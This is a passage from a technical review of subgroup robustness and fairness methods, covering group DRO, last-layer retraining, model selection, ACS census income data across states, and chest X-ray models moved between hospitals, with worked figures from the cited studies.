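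The overall means are less reliable than this pattern because, for three datasets not in the table, they include figures that disagree with the worst-group accuracies in the paper's detailed results. On MIMICNotes, a set of hospital notes, the figure for standard training is 80.4% in the summary but 24.2% in the detailed results. Using the detailed figures for all three datasets lowers the means to about 49% for standard training and 58% for DFR, which is still the best method.

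Group labels can help. On CivilComments, DFR reached 69.7% when it could balance the identities and 62.4% when it could balance only the classes. Standard training reached about 66%. But even with group labels in training and validation, the gains were small under attribute imbalance and almost zero for unseen attributes.

### Why retraining the last layer helps

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into an answer. DFR first trains the whole network in the standard way. It then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on held-out data in which each group is equally common, or each class if the groups are unknown. This can work if the features capture the shape of the bird as well as the background, and the original last layer gives the background too much weight.

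Yang and colleagues tested this by balancing the data for one part of the network at a time. Balancing it for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under attribute imbalance or with unseen attributes. Balancing it for the features helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. A likely explanation is that a network trained on few examples of a group lacks useful features for it, and a new last layer cannot supply them.

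More varied pretraining sometimes raised scores on the worst group. On NICO++, a vision transformer (a common type of image model) with standard training scored 33.3% on the worst group after pretraining on 1.2 million images and 50.0% after pretraining on 3.6 billion.

Last-layer retraining can help even if the held-out data look as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this was because held-out images escape neural collapse, in which training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point that mostly reflects the larger groups. But they found no neural collapse within the usual length of training on four datasets. Retraining helped when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same.

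Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), adjusted for class size, where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Since the model gets small groups wrong more often, this increases their weight. The explanation also fits DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds. The validation images there, unlike the training images, show each type of bird equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the backgrounds.

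### Two X-ray datasets and the cost in precision

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert but lowered it from 68.6% to 67.4% on MIMIC-CXR, although the two datasets pose similar problems. Both consist of chest X-rays, the model has to predict whether an image has the label "no finding", and the groups combine this label with race and sex. The main difference is the class balance, since "no finding" applies to about 10% of the images in CheXpert and 40% in MIMIC-CXR. Without group labels, group DRO can help only if the model does badly on an entire class, and on MIMIC-CXR the model did about equally well on both classes.

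Group DRO's gain on CheXpert came with a drop in worst-case precision, from 42.3% under standard training to 28.6%. Precision is the share of images given a label that really have it, and worst-case precision is the lowest value for any class. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are clear, the reported averages imply that a model with standard training would correctly label about 47 of them as clear, but would also label 61 of the 900 that show a problem as clear. With group DRO, those numbers would be 79 and 187. Precision for the clear label would be 47/108 (44%) with standard training and 79/266 (30%) with group DRO, close to the reported figures. Group DRO therefore benefits healthy patients in the worst-served group, but about three times as many X-rays that show a problem are labeled clear.

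Group DRO hardly improved the model's ability to tell the two classes apart. The probability that the model ranks a random clear X-ray above a random abnormal one rose only from 85.4% to 86.2%, while its calibration error rose from 5.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO mostly made the model predict "no finding" more often, and lowering the original model's threshold would probably have had a similar effect.

Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in other datasets, with worst-case precision falling almost linearly as worst-group accuracy rose. When groups are defined partly by the label, accuracy within a group is calculated only from the people who really have that label, so it does not measure how many others receive it by mistake. If the label is rare, these mistakes can easily outnumber the correct cases, and a developer who reports only worst-group accuracy would miss them.

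### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers save many versions of a model during training and have to pick one. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules with an ideal pick, the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. On six representative datasets, the version with the highest overall accuracy averaged 15.0 points below the ideal pick in worst-group accuracy, while the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class averaged 1.8 points below. On all twelve datasets, the gaps were 10.2 and 2.4 points.

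The difference between selecting by overall accuracy and by worst-class accuracy was largest on CheXpert, where the first lost 30.9 points and the second 0.4. A model that never answers "no finding" is 90% accurate there, so selecting by overall accuracy favours versions that do badly on the rare class. Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem and requires only the ordinary labels. However, it can't show whether a model does badly on a group within a class, and selecting by it lost 6.9 points on CXRMultisite, where the hospital that took an X-ray is a strong clue to whether the patient has pneumonia. Picking the version with the smallest accuracy gap between classes was much riskier and lost 27.2 points on NICO++, because a model can have a small gap by being equally poor on every class.

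Many researchers still use group labels to select models. *ProME* (2026) presents a method that trains without group labels but needs them in the validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used validation data as skewed as the training data, which is more realistic. It found that the smallest groups then had too few examples to select models reliably.

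Another approach is to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that such methods fail on group-mix shifts with strong spurious correlations. They worked much better on single categories from PACS (a set of photos, cartoons and other pictures), which had no such correlations. There, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

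Overall scores can also mislead people who compare language models. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested 36 models on 19 benchmarks and grouped each benchmark's questions into clusters of similar ones. Removing questions from over-represented clusters changed scores little on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but often changed them significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

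### Choosing the groups

When a model does worse for women than for men, balancing the sexes or running group DRO on them can backfire, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They took the idea from a real X-ray model with an accuracy gap between the sexes. Balancing the sexes had not closed the gap, because the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women.

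They recreated this situation in four datasets. In their version of CheXpert, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker was a spurious clue. The clue matched the correct answer for 95% of the patients of one sex and 80% of the other, but was useless in the test data. They then applied four mitigation methods with different groupings. Grouping by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex, gave worse results than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in another four.

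Reweighting the two sexes cannot solve this problem. If the clue is right for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, it is right for at least 80% of any mixture of the two, so the model will still learn to rely on it. Weighting groups defined by both the clue and the label can reduce the clue's accuracy to 50%. Across the four datasets, accuracy for the worse-off sex (or its equivalent) was 70.5% without mitigation, with a gap of 6.4 points between the sexes. Grouping by sex alone gave an accuracy of 69.4% and a gap of 7.2 points, grouping by clue and label gave 77.9% and 3.2 points, and grouping by sex, clue and label gave the best results, 79.2% and 2.0 points.

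Splitting groups more finely did no harm, and reweighting still helped when some of the group labels were wrong. But Alloula and colleagues studied only spurious correlations, and they knew the cause of the gap because they had created it. Developers of a real system would first have to find the cause.

### Choosing the mix of training data

Collecting equal amounts of data from every group can be expensive, and it may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied this with a simple model of two features, one core and one spurious, which both follow bell curves. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each feature separates its two values, and let τ be the weight that the classifier gives to the spurious feature relative to the core one. If both labels are equally common and the classifier favours neither,

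accuracy = Φ((m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The plus sign applies to groups whose spurious attribute matches the label, and the minus sign to the others. With m₁ = m₂ = 2, balanced training data make the best τ zero, and every group has an accuracy of 92%. If a skewed mix raises τ to 0.5, accuracy becomes 97% for matching groups and 74% for the rest.

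Pan and colleagues averaged the four group accuracies for each of 49³ mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921, but a tenth of all mixes scored at least 0.918, and some of these were far from balanced. Experiments with 343 mixes on image and text datasets gave similar results.

The formula also shows which data to add next. Three numbers describe the mix, namely the share of positive labels and the share of matching attributes within each label. The gradient of the average accuracy A gives the change in these numbers that improves A fastest, so developers can repeatedly update

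new mix = old mix + step size × ∇A/|∇A|

This direction can differ from the one that leads straight to balanced groups. In one variant of Waterbirds, over-sampling the small groups until all four were the same size barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Over-sampling towards a mix found with the gradient raised it to 54.1%. (The paper's figures for under-sampling to balance cannot be right, since they put the worst group's accuracy above the average across all groups.) However, the researchers chose the variant's starting mix because the two directions differed there. The method also needs estimates of m₁ and m₂, and most of the analysis covers only two attributes with two values each.

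### Whether different biases are equivalent

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, argues that spurious correlations, imbalances and unfairness are versions of one problem. The paper measures bias as I(Ŷ; A | Y), which is how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about an attribute A once the true label Y is known. This is zero if equalized odds holds. The central claim is that two problems with similar bias will have similar worst-group accuracy, provided that their inputs overlap enough. The paper also converts a correlation into an imbalance:

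r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) × P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)

Here α is the difference between the share of positive examples that have the attribute and the share of negative examples that do, and r is the ratio of positive to negative examples among those with the attribute. If 90 of 100 positives and 10 of 100 negatives have the attribute, α is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and r is 90/10 = 9. These values describe the same dataset in two ways, so the match between them does not show that two different problems are equally harmful.

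The central claim has a simple counterexample. A model that is 90% accurate for every group on one dataset and 70% accurate for every group on another can have zero bias on both, even though its worst-group accuracies are 20 points apart. The experiments are also inconclusive. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracies agree within 3% for equivalent problems, but the listed difference is larger in three of the six pairs. For CelebA and a set of census records, the listed difference is 3.7 points, but another table in the paper gives accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% under standard training.

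SubpopBench supports a narrower version of the idea. Retraining the last layer on balanced data helped with both spurious correlation and class imbalance, and Mehta likewise found that group DRO and DFR carried over between these two problems with a loss of less than three points. Retraining the last layer did not help with attribute imbalance, although that is also a matter of group sizes. If a group is missing altogether, as in the Waterbirds test with two groups removed, the ratio r can be infinite and reweighting cannot help.

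## Predicting income from US census data across states and groups

For years, fairness researchers tested their methods on UCI Adult, a table of data from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used it. They built a larger replacement from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year.

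The ACS Income dataset keeps the $50,000 income threshold. The 2018 edition covers 1,664,500 working people and records ten facts about each, including age, race and sex. The dataset has separate editions for every state and Puerto Rico, and for every year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on one place or year and test it on another.

### Accuracy and missed high earners

In 1994, about 76% of Americans earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women. A simple model trained on UCI Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. For these two groups, predicting that everyone earned less than $50,000 would have been nearly as accurate. Ding and colleagues also trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. On the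 1994 data, this model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners but only 46.5% of Black ones.

The gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points in the 2018 data, even though it covered 32 times as many people. The same kind of model correctly identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black ones. The two tasks are not quite the same, because $50,000 was worth much less in 2018. Ding and colleagues contrast this with tasks like face recognition, where a good enough model could get almost every answer right and more data can push every group's errors towards zero. The facts on a census form do not determine a person's income, so even the best model will make mistakes, and its error rates will generally differ between groups if one has fewer high earners.

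### Moving a model to another state

Ding and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on data from one state and tested them on the other 49. They measured accuracy and the difference between racial groups in the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000. Both varied widely between states, and either could be better or worse than in the training state. When they adjusted the thresholds to give demographic parity in the training state, the model did not always have it in other states. Results changed less over time than between states. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, and the difference between racial groups hardly changed.

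A model can easily lose demographic parity in a new state because the share of each group it flags as high earners depends on how common high incomes are in that group. Suppose a model correctly flags 70% of high earners in each of two groups and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 40% of each group are high earners, it flags 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34% of each. In a state where 40% of one group and 25% of the other are high earners, it flags 34% and 25% respectively. Equalized odds still holds, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that it always carries over when only the outcome rates within groups change.

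Developers can instead adjust the model separately in each state. For the US as a whole, this gave an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national model with adjusted thresholds. The gap between white and Black people was below one point with both approaches.

Kim and colleagues, whose work on TabPFN came up earlier, report figures for three shifts between states. They define each group by an attribute and the person's actual income, such as women who earn more than $50,000. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees.

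| Tested in | Trained in the same state | Trained in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 76.4 | 62.0 (Arizona) |
| Michigan | 62.8 | 72.0 (Massachusetts) |
| Arizona | 59.0 | 59.0 (Michigan) |

On average, worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points, but some results differed widely. The Arizona model did 14 points worse in Massachusetts than a model trained there, while the Massachusetts model did 9 points better in Michigan than a local one. This is probably because Massachusetts has more high earners, so a model trained there predicts high incomes more readily, which helps if the worst-served group elsewhere consists of high earners.

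### Tree ensembles and specialised methods

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, asked whether methods designed for fairness or robustness are worth using on tabular data. They compared 17 kinds of model: four tree ensembles, seven robust methods including group DRO, three fairness methods, and three baselines such as logistic regression. The eight datasets included ACS Income, UCI Adult and COMPAS, and each had four groups, usually defined by race and sex. They trained over 340,000 versions of these models with different settings.

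In a comparison of the most accurate version of each model, no method had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than the tree-based models on any dataset. Two specialised methods scored slightly higher than any tree-based model, one on UCI Adult and one on crime data, but the differences were not statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, including ACS Income, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the robust methods, both overall and for the worst group.

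Tree-based models also took much less computing time. On ACS Income, 12,000 versions of XGBoost took one day on a CPU, or about 7 seconds each. For one robust method, 3,250 versions took 58 days of GPU time, or 26 minutes each.

Across versions of the same model, overall and worst-group accuracy tended to rise together, with a median correlation of 0.87. A developer who tunes a model for overall accuracy will therefore usually help the worst group too, but the gap between groups can still grow. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% for one group and from 75% to 77% for another, the gap grows from five points to seven. Accuracy can also hide the kind of error that matters, as with the Black high earners in the 1994 data.

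The robust methods' weak results could come from their neural networks instead of the robust objective, so the comparison does not show that robust training is useless. These methods all used neural networks, which tend to do worse than tree-based models on tabular data, and their training procedures do not work with ordinary trees. Gardner and colleagues also tested every model on data from the same source as its training data.

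Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) moved models between places in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. They used their benchmark, WhyShift, to compare 22 methods in seven settings, such as a move from California to Puerto Rico. Tree ensembles were competitive on the target data in six of the seven, but they lost as much accuracy in the move as other models did. They apparently did well in the new place because they were more accurate to begin with. Fairness methods built on XGBoost did not clearly improve on plain XGBoost. In a 2025 revision with 45 methods, robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones.

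### Foundation models for tables

Pretrained models now compete with tree-based models on tabular data, but pretraining has not solved the problem of poor accuracy for some groups. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared XGBoost, TabPFN and two versions of TabPFN that they had adapted for changes in the mix of groups. One version applies group DRO to estimated groups. The other uses several subsets of the training data to make different predictions of the outcome, then trains against the worst mixture of these predictions. In the table, "mean" is the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies, in percent.

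| Model | Five other datasets, mean | Five other datasets, worst group | ACS Income, same state, mean | ACS Income, same state, worst group | ACS Income, new state, mean | ACS Income, new state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 79.1 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 79.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN with group DRO | 79.3 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
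| TabPFN with mixed predictions | 79.1 | 69.3 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 |

TabPFN on its own was hardly better than XGBoost, while the adapted versions were much better for the worst group. This seems to contradict Gardner and colleagues because the two studies define groups differently. A group such as "Black women" contains both high and low earners, so a model can miss many of the high earners and still be accurate for the group. If high-earning Black women are a separate group, the same mistakes make accuracy for that group very low. Part of the gain may therefore come from predicting the rarer outcome more often, as happened with the chest X-rays in CheXpert.

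The adaptation also hurt performance in some places. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN already reached 77.0% on the worst group, group DRO lowered this to 70.9% and the mean from 83.0% to 80.0%.

### Whether equal error rates can repair a skewed sample

Suppose a survey covers 900 men and 100 women, but half of the people in the target population are women. A developer can choose between three models with these error rates, in percent:

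| Model | Men | Women | Survey (90% men) | Population (50% men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Standard training picks A, which has the lowest error in the survey but the highest in the population. Reweighting corrects this by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the survey. Each man counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 people and each woman as 0.5/0.1 = 5. Model B makes 135 errors on men, which count as 75, and 20 errors on women, which count as 100. Its weighted error is therefore 175 out of 1,000, or 17.5%, the same as in the population, so training on the weighted survey picks B.

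A developer who instead requires equal error rates gets C. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when this helps. If only the group mix changes, C has a lower average error than A when

share of men in the target < (A's error for women − C's error) / (A's error for women − A's error for men)

Here the right-hand side is (30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 0.6. C is therefore better than A if men make up less than 60% of the target, and worse if they make up more. In the half-female population, requiring equal error rates appears to improve accuracy by two points.

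In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) argue that developers should compare C with B, the best model for the correct mix, rather than with A. In that comparison, equalizing error rates lowers performance by half a point. The apparent gain arose only because A was trained on the wrong mix.

Full reweighting has a drawback of its own. The 100 women in the survey now carry half of the total weight, so the model may fit their peculiarities. Asiaee and Aryan therefore aim for a mix between the two:

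women's share of the weight = (1 − γ) × share in the target + γ × share in the source

The best γ lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the small group has few examples, or when similar models suit both groups. In a simulation with a source share of 10% and a target share of 50%, a share of about 30% worked best.

One paper's example uses 1,000 training records from UCI Adult, 5% of them from women, and a test set that is half female. Requiring demographic parity appeared to help, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but partial reweighting without a fairness constraint reached 77.5%, 1.3 points higher. These figures are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, where standard training reached 82.3% with 1,000 records and only 1% women. The main experiments suggest that having the wrong mix of men and women in the training data affects accuracy much less than the constraint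 does. With 10% women in the training data, partial reweighting raised accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.1%, and adding demographic parity lowered it to 78.5%.

That tradeoff is specific to one criterion and one dataset. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that equality must reduce accuracy if nothing can improve the model for the worst-served group. But it cites cases where researchers improved both equality and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

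A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the skew completely. As in the clinic example, the group mix has no effect on the average error of a model that serves every group equally well. Among such models, the best one in the survey is also the best one in the population. So if the best model for the population happens to have equal error rates, requiring them will find it, however skewed the survey is. (In the table, the best model is B, whose error rates differ.)

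Equalized odds applies to each type of error separately, so the average error still depends on how common high earners are. Maity and colleagues show that enforcing equalized odds recovers the best model if that model satisfies the constraint and the survey has the right overall share of high earners. This holds even if the survey has the wrong proportions of each group among high earners and among everyone else.

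The constraint can do harm if the overall share is wrong. Suppose a population has two groups of 400 people, each with 200 high earners, and a survey misses 180 of the high earners in group 2. For each group, the developer can use a strict threshold, which misses 45% of high earners and wrongly flags 10% of the others, or a lenient one, which misses 20% and wrongly flags 25%.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Errors in the survey (620 people) | Errors in the population (800 people) |
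|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Strict | 119 | 200 |
| Strict | Strict | 139 | 220 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 144 | 180 |

Standard training picks the lenient threshold for group 1 and the strict one for group 2. Equalized odds requires the same threshold for both, and the strict one looks better in the survey, so the developer chooses it. This produces 20 more errors in the population than standard training, even though the best choice, the lenient threshold for both groups, also satisfies equalized odds.

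Maity and colleagues tested the favourable case on COMPAS. They adjusted the target so that four groups, defined by sex and race, were equally common, and left the share of reoffenders unchanged. Requiring equalized odds raised accuracy on the target from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on data with the original group mix. Their baseline used the skewed sample without reweighting, so the test does not show that the constraint was needed to raise accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan's experiment on COMPAS used a different group mix, and partial reweighting alone raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%.

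### Different people or different incomes for similar people

Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded facts are equally likely to have a high income in both places. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting each loss of accuracy into two parts. They compared a model's errors in the two places on the same mix of inputs, so any difference had to come from a difference in how inputs relate to income. They attributed the rest of the loss to the different mix of inputs.

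Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or years. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome caused more than half of the fall, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. These figures cover only large losses, but those are the ones developers most need to prevent, and reweighting would not prevent most of the loss.

Accuracy on ACS Income, for instance, fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and a change in the relation between the features and income accounted for 89% of the loss. The change was largest for college graduates in jobs such as management and education. Wang and colleagues suspected that language played a part, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency, which the original survey recorded but ACS Income leaves out, the loss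 shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. People with the same education, job and English proficiency apparently had more similar chances of a high income in the two places than people matched only on education and job.

The extra column did not noticeably help a model moved from California to South Dakota. If developers do not know which fact is missing, they can collect labelled examples from the target region. In the Puerto Rico case, 250 records from the part of the population where the relation between the inputs and income had changed most were more useful than 250 random ones.

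Wang and colleagues found that the relation between the inputs and income changed little between demographic groups. When they changed the share of people under 25 in the Californian data, almost all of the loss in performance came from the change in the inputs. On this dataset, a method that corrects for the mix of groups can therefore address much of the difference between young and old workers, but little of the difference between California and Puerto Rico.

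### Calibration for many groups at once

When only the inputs change, developers may not need to know the target population in advance. Suppose 40% of workers in one state have a degree, and 60% of those with a degree are high earners, compared with 25% of the rest. Overall, 39% are high earners, so a model that gives every worker a 39% chance is calibrated in that state. In a state where only 20% have a degree, the true share is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 25% = 32%, so the model's predictions are too high on average. A model calibrated separately for workers with and without a degree gives chances of 60% and 25%, which average to 32% in the new state.

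Multicalibration extends this to a large collection of overlapping groups, such as graduates, women over 50 and part-time teachers. For every group and every predicted value v, the share of high earners among members who receive the prediction v must be close to v. An algorithm can achieve this by searching for a group and a value where the predictions are too high or too low, correcting them, and repeating until no such errors remain. Each correction lowers the average squared error, so the process must end.

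Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal Adaptability* why such a model works for populations it has never seen. Let w(X) be the frequency of inputs X in the target divided by their frequency in the source. Under covariate shift,

average outcome in the target = average of w(X) × Y in the source

If w can be approximated by a combination of groups in the collection, the model's errors cancel out under these weights, and Y can be replaced by the prediction p(X):

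average of w(X) × Y in the source ≈ average of w(X) × p(X) in the source = average prediction in the target

So developers can train the model without knowing w, then apply it to unlabelled records from a new state and average its predictions. Kim and Kern's team proved that these estimates are nearly as accurate as those from weights designed for that target.

The guarantee concerns averages, so the model may still make many mistakes about individuals. Its error rates may also differ between groups, because calibration and equalized odds conflict when high incomes are more common in one group. The guarantee also fails if the relation between people's characteristics and income changes. For example, if only 35% of graduates in the new state were high earners, the model would still predict 60%.

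## Chest X-ray models moved to other hospitals

The census records list age, sex and race in separate columns, which a developer can delete. An X-ray has no such columns, but a neural network can infer all three from the image, much more accurately than radiologists can. A model trained to detect disease could therefore use a patient's apparent age or race as a shortcut, a clue that goes with the disease in the training data but has no medical basis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how such shortcuts relate to missed diagnoses, and whether a model that is fair in one hospital stays fair in others. (Four of the five researchers had also built SubpopBench.)

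### One home hospital and five outside datasets

The main experiment used X-rays from a Boston hospital for training and five other datasets to represent the places where a developer might later sell the model. The table gives the percentage of images with each label and the percentage from patients aged 80 or over.

| Dataset | Location | Images | "No finding" | Fluid around the lungs | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung | Aged 80+ |
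|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0 | 38.6 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | – | 28.4 | 0.9 |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 22.6 |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

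Each model predicted one of the four labels. The researchers used standard training, group DRO and four other methods. The first, resampling, makes the groups equally common in training. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. A variant, CDANN, also takes the diagnosis into account. The last method averages the model's parameters over the course of training. The researchers trained 3,456 models in total, three for each combination of four labels, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six methods and twelve settings.

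Yang and colleagues measured fairness by missed diagnoses. They used the false-negative rate for the three diseases and the false-positive rate for "no finding", because a false positive there is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy. They compared patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40, Black with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

### Reading age, sex and race from a model's features

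To find out what a disease model encodes about its patients, the researchers froze the network and trained a logistic regression to predict each patient's age group, sex or race from the network's features. They scored this classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The features contained a lot of information about all three attributes, although the network was trained only to detect disease. The same models also missed diagnoses at different rates across groups, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

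Models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation across models was R = 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung.

A correlation like this does not prove that the models used a shortcut, since a model may encode a patient's age without relying on it. Calibration can also produce the same pattern. If younger patients are less often ill, a calibrated model that recognises age will give them lower probabilities of disease and miss more of their illnesses, as in the clinic's South district. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test images so that disease rates and the mix of age and race were uniform. Some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "no finding", but significant ones remained. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical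 Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar precaution, sampling the same mix of findings for every group. This guards against comparing groups with different illnesses, but it can't rule out the calibration explanation, because the model would have learned its lower probabilities during training.

An experiment that changes the encoding is better evidence than a correlation. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the X-rays before training, which made age, sex and race harder to detect. Disparities in error rates fell by a relative 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each disparity remained. The distortions may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model less sensitive to the patient's position.

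### Closing the gap at home, and what it can cost

With standard training in Boston, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC for the disease. Results were similar for other diseases and attributes, and Yang and colleagues concluded that giving up a little overall performance could make the models much fairer.

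Models with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses did worse on other measures. For "no finding", their calibration differed more between groups. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. This is the conflict between equalized odds and calibration from the clinic example. Differences in calibration matter if doctors use the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide who should have a CT scan. The models with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses also had lower average precision.

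A gap can also close because the model gets worse for the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. If a model that misses 20% of illnesses in women and 10% in men is replaced by one that misses 22% in both, the gap disappears but the model is worse for everybody. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equalized odds often has this effect. In their own experiments, the home results also held for the AUROC of the worst-served group, which suggests that the remedies were not just making the models worse. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and two models with the same AUROC can miss very different numbers of illnesses at the threshold a hospital uses. Developers therefore need to report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

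### Accuracy carried over better than fairness

The researchers then applied the Boston models to the outside datasets. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, for every label and attribute. But the fairness gap in Boston was negatively correlated with the gap elsewhere for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and three more had only a weak positive correlation (R below 0.5).

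For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's gap across age groups in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so models with a small gap in Boston also tended to have a small gap elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The models with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in Boston often did not have the best trade-off elsewhere.

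These 16 results have two limitations. Only the Stanford dataset recorded race, so every result involving race comes from the move from Boston to Stanford. For age and sex, the researchers merged the outside datasets, so a gap between groups may partly reflect differences between hospitals. For example, patients over 80 are common in the Alicante data and almost absent from the Bethesda data, so a model that did badly in Alicante would appear to do badly on older patients.

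Changes in disease rates alone cannot explain why fairness failed to carry over, because equalized odds still holds when only those rates change, as in the census example. Something else must have changed, such as the equipment, the severity of the cases or the way each hospital labelled them. The decision threshold may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, to best balance finding ill patients against avoiding false alarms, and groups with equal error rates at one threshold can have unequal rates at another. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such unequal error rates to the threshold that all groups share.

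### Splitting the gap after a move

To find out which group a move has harmed, Yang and colleagues split the new gap into parts. Let W and M be the error rates for women and men. Adding and subtracting the source error rates gives

W(target) − M(target) = [W(source) − M(source)] + [W(target) − W(source)] − [M(target) − M(source)]

or, in words,

gap in the target = gap in the source + (increase for women − increase for men).

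The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any kind of shift. It also explains why a fair model can become unfair. If the gap between two groups is zero at the original hospital, it stays at zero only if performance drops by the same amount for both groups.

The paper's example goes in the opposite direction to the main experiment, with a "no finding" model trained at Stanford and applied in Boston. At Stanford, the gap between women and men was −0.1 points, which is not significant. In Boston, the false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. Of every 1,000 ill women, the model therefore declared 39 more healthy than it had at Stanford, compared with 8 more of every 1,000 ill men. The parts sum to −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points, while the paper reports a gap of 3.2. Rounding can only just account for the difference, since the largest sum that fits the rounded figures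 is 3.15. (If the gap at Stanford was really +0.1, the sum is exactly 3.2.)

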